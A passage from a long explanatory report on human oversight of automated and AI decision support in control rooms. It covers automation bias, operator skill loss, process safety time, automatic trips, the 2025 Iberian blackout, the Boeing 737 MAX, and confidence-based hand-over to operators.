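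The AI did not significantly reduce errors in any scenario (p = 0.18 in the flood). Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood, and these rank the groups differently:

| Model | No added aids | Prioritised alarms | Plus on-screen procedures | Plus AI support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

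The second row rises steadily partly because the regression gives the group number a single coefficient. For people who are alike in other respects, it can only predict a steady rise or a steady fall from one group to the next. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction, but with 21 people in each of the last two groups, the gap between its 36% and 31% amounts to one person. An experiment of this size is likely to detect only a true difference of roughly 40 percentage points or more, so the results don't establish whether the AI helped, hurt or did nothing in the flood.

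The results show that reaction time is a poor measure of success. It did not help either model predict who would fail, and the number of alarms and the difficulty of the scenario were much better predictors. The AI's advice during the alarm flood was also limited, because Mietkiewicz and colleagues found it infeasible to model the whole process and modeled only the parts this scenario needed.

Participants with AI support also scored lower on questions about the state of the plant that the researchers asked during the scenarios. The two groups did not differ significantly when they rated their own awareness afterwards, so if the drop was real, the people affected did not notice it.

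Two other papers from the same project do little to settle the matter. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report in the abstract that awareness rose with AI, but in the results that it fell. They also contradict themselves on which group performed better overall. Within the AI group, those who followed the suggestions most closely had better awareness, which would be unexpected if they were simply depending on the AI. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) found that people with AI support had smaller pupils (p = 0.003), a sign of lower mental load. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Smaller pupils could mean that the AI had made the work easier or that the operators were paying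 less attention.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong, without checking. It produces errors of commission, such as acting on wrong advice, and errors of omission, such as missing a problem that the machine did not flag. These correspond to too much compliance and too much reliance, respectively. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured omissions in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. Students with no aid missed 3% of the events, while those whose aid failed to flag the same events missed 41%.

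The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools, citing an experiment with 2,784 participants. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), online workers in the United States checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they spotted an error, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors. Cash bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

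The finding about effort matters for control rooms, even though it comes from people checking emissions tables at home, a very different task from running a reactor. If operators can approve an AI's proposal with one click but must diagnose the fault by hand and write a justification to reject it, the design favours approval. This would be worst in an alarm flood, when operators have the least time.

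Experts are susceptible too, though apparently less so. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that limit 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The study's automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases divided by all 560 assessments. But that total includes assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice must sway experts who are right more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

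*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies like those five probably overstate how readily a trained operator would accept bad advice about a familiar plant.

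Better AI can make the bias worse, because people check less when a system is nearly always right. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 10% of cases and operators catch half of those errors. A new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, so operators check less and catch only a tenth of its errors. Wrong advice now gets through in 0.9% of cases, down from 5%, but the operator barely works as a safeguard. A safety calculation that counts the operator as an independent layer of protection would be badly wrong.

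### Losing the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gradually erodes the skills operators need when it fails. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which includes taking over after a failure. But operators who rarely control the plant by hand get worse at it. Taking over also demands more skill than routine control did, because something unusual has happened.

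Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Designers therefore add an alarm, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. FirstEnergy's control room ran into this problem twenty years later. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant often still have the skills they learned from running it manually, so the loss of skill may not show until a later generation takes over. The most reliable automation may need the most spending on operator training.

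Later evidence supports part of this. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors detected precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the drop. In a 2014 simulator study of 16 airline pilots, Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but the pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Similarly, a control-room operator might still be able to close a valve but be worse at working out which one to close.

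Most experiments could not detect such a change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of people working with algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use. They propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose operators who have never had an AI diagnose 70% of faults correctly. With the AI they get 80% right at first and 85% after a year, but only 60% if someone then switches it off:

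Immediate effect: 80 − 70 = +10 points

Habituation effect: 85 − 80 = +5 points

Global effect: 85 − 70 = +15 points

Skilling effect: 60 − 70 = −10 points

An ordinary trial would measure something like the 15-point gain but miss the 10-point loss. On these figures, operators would still diagnose more faults overall unless the AI was unavailable more than 60% of the time. The loss matters because an AI is most likely to fail in conditions unlike its training data, which may also be the most dangerous ones.

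### When people catch the machine's errors

People sometimes catch errors that a machine has made with great confidence. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov knew the system was new, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. He also knew, independently of the system, what an attack should look like, and he doubted that a real one would begin with so few missiles.

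Operators can also err by overriding a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public. Kahn and colleagues note that rejecting correct advice can be as harmful as accepting wrong advice, so a remedy that only makes operators more suspicious could do harm. The cadets' training may explain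 the difference, but so may the academy's selection of students, and the survey cannot separate the two.

Training has a clearer effect when it includes failures. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid on a simulated process plant. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more readings before accepting its advice, though still not all the readings they needed to check. A plant could do the same by inserting wrong AI diagnoses into simulator sessions. The sessions should also include correct diagnoses that look surprising, so that operators learn to check advice rather than just refuse it.

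Changes to the interface can also help. Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that people accepted wrong advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's answer. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Such designs also use up response time, so in a control room they suit a slow drift better than a pressure rise that leaves one minute to act. Selective prediction is another approach, in which the model gives no advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a net benefit for clinicians, but also more missed cases. People may take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators did.

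Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) find in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the benefits of training and of showing confidence scores vary from study to study. A plant that adopts either measure cannot assume it is working.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person can reduce a system's risks only if they have all of the following: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. FirstEnergy's operators had the power to cut demand but did not know they needed to. Someone who must watch an uneventful screen all night may, through no fault of their own, lack the self-control the job requires.

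Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, turn similar ideas into three conditions for monitoring and two for intervention. Each can become a test for a control room:

| Condition | A test for the control room |
|---|---|
| The information is available | Can the operator see a reading that the AI does not use? Does a failed alarm system announce itself? |
| The operator can detect it | Do operators notice it during a simulated alarm flood? |
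| The operator can interpret it | Can they tell true alerts from false ones that look equally plausible? |
| The operator is able to act | May they shut the plant down without asking, and have they recently practised doing it by hand? |
| The action is feasible | Does it take effect before the harm occurs? |

Gaube and colleagues used their framework to describe oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They did not measure whether using the framework prevents harm. For now, it is useful for finding gaps in an oversight arrangement, but a plant still has to run the tests with its own operators.

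The framework also spreads oversight across more than one person and timescale. An engineer who reviews a detector's alerts every week might notice a month-long drift that an operator with ninety seconds cannot. Gaube and colleagues warn that when a company gives operators responsibility without the means to prevent harm, oversight creates an illusion of control, and the operator may take the blame for a design failure. For some hazards, no training or display can satisfy the last condition, because the harm occurs before a person can complete the five steps.

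## Automatic response and the time available to act

Whether a hazard needs an automatic response depends first on how much time there is to act. If a process can go from normal running to an explosion in three minutes, even an attentive, well-trained operator will probably be too late to stop it. An automatic response can close a valve within seconds at any hour, while an operator may hesitate because a shutdown would cost money.

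### Process safety time

Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harm, if nobody and nothing intervenes. The definition in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, which comes from the international standard IEC 61508, starts the clock when something fails. It adds that a safety system should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start the clock at the alarm instead, which gives a simple estimate:

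time from alarm to harm = (value at which harm occurs − alarm level) / rate of change

Suppose the tank from the earlier examples normally runs at 6 bar, has its alarm set at 8 bar and its trip at 10 bar, and would rupture at 12 bar.

| Rate of pressure rise | Failure to alarm | Alarm to trip | Trip to rupture | Process safety time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bar a minute | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
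| 2 bar a minute | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute | 3 minutes |

Real deviations rarely proceed at a constant rate, so Akintoye and Harrow check the estimate against a dynamic simulation of the plant. They simulated three scenarios for a distillation column that recovers xylene. In the first, the column's overhead valve closed and the pressure rose from 0.6 bar towards the design limit of 5.3 bar, with the alarm at 0.9 bar. In the second, a compressor lost its upstream cooling, and in the third, the liquid at the bottom of the column drained away. The time between alarm and design limit was well below 20 minutes in all three. According to Akintoye and Harrow, the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191 recommends allowing 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm could not count as a layer of protection in any of the scenarios.

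### What has to fit into the time

An operator's response has to include detection, diagnosis and action, and then the plant itself needs time to respond. On the tank, a reasonable estimate might be:

Detection, including a 15-second delay timer: 0.5 minutes

Diagnosis: 10 minutes

Action: 2 minutes

Valve closure and end of the pressure rise: 1 minute

Total: 13.5 minutes

During the slow pressure rise, there are 20 minutes between the alarm and the rupture, so the operator could prevent the accident, although the trip would shut the tank's inlet first. During the fast rise, there are only two minutes, and the operator would need almost seven times that long to respond.

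The ten minutes for diagnosis come from *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017). Bridges, a process-safety consultant, allows five minutes if the alarm's meaning is obvious and the process is simple, and ten if the operator has to work out the cause. A fault that nobody has seen before doesn't qualify. He recommends giving operators at least five minutes in total if they can act from the control room and at least ten if someone has to go out into the plant. These minimums are much shorter than EEMUA's 20 to 30 minutes, so a designer's choice of guidance can determine whether an alarm counts as protection.

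Bridges cites 1983 estimates for nuclear control rooms, which give operators a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99% within 40. By those estimates, an operator with only 10 minutes has a 10% chance of failing to diagnose the problem. That already equals the total failure rate that safety analyses usually assume for an operator, leaving no allowance for other errors such as missing the alarm or closing the wrong valve.

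The other steps can take much longer than designers expect. If operators discover a problem only on rounds made every four hours, detection may take four hours. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) mentions manual valves that take several people more than an hour to close. Better decision support can shorten diagnosis, but the fastest average response with AI support in the formaldehyde-plant experiments was still 63 seconds, longer than the interval between alarm and trip in the tank's fast pressure rise.

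### How an automatic trip works

Engineers call a protective trip of this kind a safety instrumented function. It has three parts: sensors that measure the process, a logic solver that applies a fixed rule to the readings, and a final element, usually a valve or a breaker, that brings the process to a safe state. On the tank, the logic solver cuts the power to a small solenoid valve when the pressure reaches 10 bar. This releases the compressed air holding the inlet valve open, and a spring closes the inlet valve. A power failure or a broken air line also closes it, so many equipment faults cause an unnecessary shutdown rather than a missed one. After a trip, the valve normally stays shut until someone resets it, so the process cannot restart by itself while the cause is still there.

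The standard IEC 61511 grades automatic safety functions by how often they fail when needed. A function at safety integrity level 1 fails between one time in 10 and one in 100. The range for level 2 is one in 100 to one in 1,000, and for level 3 it is one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Reaching these levels requires regular testing of the whole function, from the sensor to the valve.

An automatic trip also needs time to work. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade magazine, divides process safety time into the time before the process reaches the trip setting and the time left for the trip to act. In its worked example of a cooling-water spray failure, PTQ estimates that the trip would take 15 to 60 seconds. On the fast-rising tank, a 15-second trip would leave a margin of 45 seconds, and a 60-second trip would leave none.

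The response can also become slower with age. Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, gives as examples a temperature probe's protective sleeve and a valve in a fluid that leaves deposits. He advises designers to allow for this, so that a trip that passes its timing test when new is still fast enough at the end of its service life.

### Why sensors vote

A trip that relies on one sensor can fail if the sensor reads too low and misses a real danger, or reads too high and shuts the plant down unnecessarily. With two sensors, if either can cause a trip, both have to fail before the system misses a danger, but there are now two sources of spurious trips. If both must agree, spurious trips become rare, but one sensor reading too low can block a necessary trip.

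Two-out-of-three voting reduces both risks. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 2% chance per year of failing in a way that calls for a trip. If the failures are independent and nobody repairs a sensor during the year:

| Arrangement | Real dangers missed | Chance of a spurious trip in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 4% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.04% |
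| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

With two-out-of-three voting, the system misses a trip only if at least two sensors fail to detect the danger. Each sensor has a 0.01 chance of failing to detect it, and there are three possible pairs, so the chance of a missed trip is about 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003. The same calculation for spurious trips, with a 0.02 chance per sensor, gives 3 × 0.02² = 0.0012. Technicians can also test one sensor while the other two protect the plant, and they can identify a faulty sensor when it disagrees with the others.

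A shared cause of failure removes much of this benefit. If 5% of each sensor's misses came from something that affected all three, such as a wrong calibration, two-out-of-three voting would miss about 0.08% of dangers instead of 0.03%. The rest of the trip system matters even more. An inlet valve that sticks once in 50 demands would make the whole system miss at least 2% of dangers, however many sensors it had.

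The best arrangement depends on whether a missed trip or a false trip does more harm. In an example from Bridges, the inlet valve on a storage sphere closes only when two level sensors both read high. A missed trip is less serious there because excess liquid can overflow through a connecting pipe into the other spheres. For a tank with no such outlet, requiring both sensors to agree would be much harder to justify.

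### How much credit an operator gets

Operators are usually assumed to fail one time in ten, and HSE's guidance also uses this figure as a limit. If a company credits an alarm with reducing risk by up to a factor of ten, the alarm is a low-integrity safety function. If the company claims a larger reduction, the alarm counts as a safety instrumented system, and the whole function, including the operator, must meet the much stricter requirements of IEC 61511. HSL (2016), HSE's laboratory, notes that the standard also limits the ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor of less than ten when it serves as a layer of protection, and that this limit covers the operator's actions within that system.

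Bridges and Clark estimate that an operator would fail about 5% of the time if training, procedures, staffing and working conditions were all as good as possible, which they say analysts would normally round up to 10%. They give an operator no credit for correcting the mistake that started the incident, because the fatigue or misunderstanding behind it may still be there. They normally give no credit to the operator's colleagues or supervisor either, because people who work together tend to trust each other's actions.

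Companies seldom test whether their operators reach the assumed success rate. Angela Summers, president of the engineering firm SIS-TECH, told BIC Magazine that many facilities take credit for an operator's response without checking that it would work as conditions deteriorate. In her example, an inlet valve has failed open and doesn't respond when the operator follows the procedure and tries to close it, so the operator has to find another way to stop the flow in time. Until a plant has tested this under realistic conditions, she says, the protection "is still an assumption". Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, also asks whether companies do enough to ensure a 90% chance of success, and points out that the alarm itself may be faulty, disabled or shelved.

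Bridges reports that drills to measure operators' error rates are uncommon in the chemical industry, whereas US regulations require nuclear operators to take tests on abnormal procedures every year. One nuclear plant gives each operator about 60 hours a year, roughly 3% of working time, to demonstrate responses to critical alarms. In his example of a chemical plant with 20 operators and 130 credited responses, testing every operator on every response would take 2,600 tests. He suggests that grouping similar responses or testing a random sample could reduce the effort by a factor of ten or more.

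A few successful drills are weak evidence that operators will respond reliably. Showing with 95% confidence that a response fails less than 10% of the time would take 29 independent successes in a row, because an operator who failed exactly 10% of the time would still have a 4.7% chance of such a run (0.9²⁹). Operators also know when they are in a drill, so the failure rate in a real emergency could be higher.

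Where drill data are lacking, Bridges estimates the operator's failure rate by multiplying a very low baseline by factors for poor conditions and infrequent practice. In his worked example, two practices a year give a failure rate of 7.9%, just low enough for the usual credit. With one practice a year, his formula would give about 13%, too high for any credit. The exact figures are uncertain because the multipliers are his firm's adaptation of a method for nuclear plants. But they show how easily less practice can push an operator's failure rate over the limit, even with no change to the alarm or the plant.

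### When to trip on every alert

Operators have one important advantage over a simple trip, which is that they can recognise a false alert and keep the plant running. Whether this outweighs their slower and less reliable response depends on five quantities:

- **v:** the share of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value).
- **f:** the chance that the operator fails to respond to a true alert, or responds too late.
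- **w:** the chance that the operator trips the plant needlessly on a false alert.
- **A:** the cost of an accident, beyond the cost of a trip.
- **T:** the cost of a trip.

If the alert is true, an automatic trip avoids the accident that the operator would have failed to prevent, which saves f × A on average. If the alert is false, the operator avoids a needless trip with probability 1 − w, which saves (1 − w) × T. Tripping on every alert is therefore better when:

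v × f × A > (1 − v) × (1 − w) × T

Suppose the operator fails on one true alert in ten, trips needlessly on one false alert in five, and an accident costs 100 times as much as a trip. Adding a second check to the tank's detector raised its share of true alerts from 1% to 32%. The comparison then gives opposite answers for the detector with and without that check:

With the check (v = 0.32): 0.32 × 0.1 × 100T = 3.2T, against 0.68 × 0.8 × T ≈ 0.54T

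Without it (v = 0.01): 0.01 × 0.1 × 100T = 0.1T, against 0.99 × 0.8 × T ≈ 0.79T

Automation is better in the first case and the operator in the second. The two are equal when about 7.4% of alerts are true. This break-even point changes greatly with the operator's reliability and the cost of an accident:

| Chance that the operator fails or is late | Break-even share of true alerts if A = 100T | Break-even share if A = 1,000T |
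|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

The last row describes a hazard that develops too fast for anyone to respond. Automatic response is then cheaper even if only 1% of alerts are true and an accident costs just 100 times as much as a trip. But this detector raises more than 14 alerts a day, and no plant could run with that many shutdowns. The comparison shows only which option is cheaper. If both are unacceptable, the plant needs a better detector or a safer design.

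A plant has good reason to give the operator the first chance to respond to an incident and let an automatic trip take over later. When the tank reaches 8 bar, the cause may still be harmless and the operator may have time to investigate. At 10 bar, real danger is much more likely and there is much less time, so v and f have both risen. The strength of the evidence behind the trip also matters more than the trip's speed. A learned detector that shut the plant down at the first unusual reading would be just as fast, but far more of its trips would be spurious.

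The formula also assumes that every trip causes the same loss and leaves the system safe. Those assumptions are reasonable for closing a tank's inlet, but much less so for disconnecting a power station.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes it as the first of its kind because excessive voltage caused it. A 49-member panel of grid operators and regulators presented the report in March 2026.

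Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors can absorb the excess. Shunt reactors are large coils that grid operators connect when the voltage is too high and disconnect when it is too low. In Spain, operators switched them by hand.

Two episodes of oscillation disturbed the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected power lines, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. During the episodes the voltage had also dipped at times, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. The rest of the sequence, from ENTSO-E and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, took less than 90 seconds:

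| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points on the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
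| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

At 12:32, about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected. Operators could not connect the rest in time because they had to decide on and carry out each switching operation manually. They had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large trip, and another 22 before the grid began to lose synchronism. Bridges allows five minutes for the simplest diagnosis, which is far longer than the operators had.

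*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, reports that operators had already carried out more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 shunt reactors and reconnected five lines. Software that checks the grid for risks typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so its results can be out of date after several quick changes. EPRI notes that France's grid operator uses automatic switching for about half of its comparable equipment. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and both have an interest in how people judge the grid operator's actions. But the expert panel also identified manual switching as one of the causes.

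Automatic equipment also contributed to the collapse. Many generators had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid. Some disconnected at too low a voltage, and others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. These trips protected the plants' own equipment, but many of the generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the grid's voltage higher and caused more generators to trip.

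Spain's rules made this more likely because they allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage. An alarm at the limit therefore left operators no time to respond before those generators could disconnect.

The grid's automatic emergency defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They disconnected customers when the frequency fell, which helps when there is too little generation but does not lower the voltage. EPRI warns that disconnecting customers can even raise it. The high voltage also did not count as a violation on the official scale for classifying grid incidents. According to a chapter of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for only 16 seconds, and the scale requires more than 30.

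The panel recommended that shunt reactors be controlled automatically and that generators, including wind and solar plants, adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage. It also called for a lower voltage limit in Spain, checks of generators' protection settings and time delays, an examination of every unexpected trip in normal operation, and emergency defences that respond to rapid voltage changes. These recommendations would add automation to voltage control and correct existing automation in generator protection. They are voluntary, and the panel cannot enforce them.

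Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's grid operator, replied that it "did not fail", as translated in Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). It blamed conventional power stations that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and at least nine incorrect disconnections of generators. It pointed out that the rules require a grid to withstand the loss of only one element, whichever it is. In its own June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica had argued that the reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that power stations were supposed to provide.

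That argument has some force, since a reactor is either connected or not, while a generator can adjust its output continuously. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and both the generators and the unused reactors could have supplied some of it. But the panel stated that it was not assigning responsibility to anyone, so its report does not clear the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. The power companies' association, Aelec, still blamed Red Eléctrica in June 2026. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Aelec's president said the operator had scheduled too few conventional generators and had ignored earlier warnings about voltage control.

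Spain has since changed how it controls voltage. By October 2026, renewable plants with 15 GW of capacity could help control it, out of a potential 32.5 GW, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026). Until the new arrangements are complete, Red Eléctrica is running more gas-fired power stations as a precaution. This had cost €783 million by August 2026, according to *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones la 'operación reforzada' tras el apagón* (Faro de Vigo, 2026).

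Red Eléctrica has also asked the government to require that control centres for power plants and large consumers be able to carry out an emergency disconnection order in under a minute (El Periódico, *Red Eléctrica pide al Gobierno más poder para desconectar de urgencia plantas*, 2026). This could help with a slower disturbance, but on 28 April an order sent at the first large trip and carried out a minute later would have taken effect after the collapse.

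Spain's competition and energy regulator has opened more than 60 cases against Red Eléctrica and power companies, many over earlier breaches of the rules. By 3 December 2026 it had calculated its first proposed fines, for minor infringements, but none was final, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, involved an automatic action that depended on a single sensor. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

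On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots pulled it back up until they lost control. The warnings were confusing, and the pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, who did not know about MCAS either, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

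Boeing then told airlines how pilots should respond, but this did not prevent the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Its pilots also cut the power to the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing about an automatic action is of limited use if the operator can no longer reverse it.

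Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, according to the US House committee that investigated the crashes. In a simulator session years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. An untested alarm response at a chemical plant has the same weakness, but in this case the pilots were supposed to protect people from the automatic system.

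Boeing's redesigned MCAS software compares both sensors and does not act if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Requiring both sensors to agree makes MCAS more likely to fail to act when it should, but this is the right trade-off for this aircraft because pilots can fly it safely without MCAS.

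## AI systems that call the operator when they are unsure

The pilots of the 737 MAX had to work out for themselves that the software was acting on a false reading. In another design, the AI does part of this work by estimating how likely each of its decisions is to be right. It handles routine cases alone, but when the estimate is low, it calls the operator and only informs or recommends. The operator doesn't have to watch thousands of correct decisions to catch a few wrong ones, but now depends on the AI's estimate of its own reliability.

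### Calibration and the hand-over rule

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Its confidence must also be higher for easy cases than for hard ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which cases to send to the operator.

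The hand-over rule compares the confidence, c, with a threshold, τ:

act if c ≥ τ; otherwise call the operator

Suppose a calibrated AI makes 1,000 decisions a day:

| Confidence | Decisions a day | Errors if the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 800 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 120 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 4 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 |

The threshold sets both the operator's workload and the number of errors that get through. If the operator gets one case in ten wrong, the results are:

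| Call the operator below | Calls a day | AI's errors | Operator's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 70% | 10 | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 30 | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 97% | 80 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 200 | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |

The total is lowest when the threshold equals the operator's success rate. Above that, the AI passes cases it would get wrong one time in 20 to an operator who fails one time in ten. With an operator who fails only one time in a hundred, thresholds of 97% and 99.5% would both reduce the total to 2.8, but the higher one would require 200 calls a day, more than the 144 alarms that the usual guidance allows.

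Calls also take up time. If a call costs k, an error costs E and the operator fails with probability h, a call is worthwhile when:

1 − c > h + k/E

The weak point in this calculation is h, because the cases that an AI finds difficult may be difficult for people too. An operator's record on ordinary cases therefore probably overstates how well they will do on the cases the AI sends them.

### The 2021 grid competition

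In 2021, RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, built a competition around this idea. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot et al., 2021) describes its design and results. Earlier editions scored AI agents on how well they ran a simulated grid alone. The organisers did not expect any grid operator to deploy such agents unsupervised soon, so the new edition also scored them on whether they warned a person before failing.

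Each agent ran a grid of 36 substations through 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps. It could see the flow on every line, and it could switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of generators. There were more than 70,000 possible switching actions. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, such as 15 minutes, disconnected itself and pushed its power onto other lines, which could start a cascade. A simulated opponent also disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. The agent failed the week as soon as any customers lost supply.

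The agent could send an alarm at any step, naming one of three areas of the grid. The organisers judged that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes' warning to study the problem. An alarm in the last ten minutes before a failure earned nothing because it was too late, and one more than an hour ahead earned nothing because it was too vague. In between, the published scores fit this formula (the paper prints it without the square):

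alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((minutes of warning − 35)/25)²) × area factor

The area factor was 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it named a wrong one. An alarm that came 45 minutes before a failure but named the wrong area therefore scored 56. A week without failure scored 100, and a failure without a valid alarm scored −200.

To stop agents from sending alarms constantly, the organisers gave each one an attention budget, representing the operator's available attention. Each alarm used one unit. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three, so an agent that used a full budget on three alarms in a row had to wait 16 hours before it could send another. The best threshold for sending an alarm therefore depends on how much of the budget is left. When little is left, an alarm now may block a more important one later, so the agent should require stronger evidence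 before it calls.

The competition represented the operator only as this number. No person took part, and alarms had no effect on the grid. A real operator's attention doesn't recover at a steady rate, and an alarm is a greater burden during a storm than on a quiet night. Alarms can also interfere with other work. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that interruptions lowered situation awareness among 44 new graduates preparing to be controllers.

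The overall score gave 70% of the weight to running the grid and 30% to alarms:

| Place | Overall | Running the grid | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5 | 59.8 | 51.9 |
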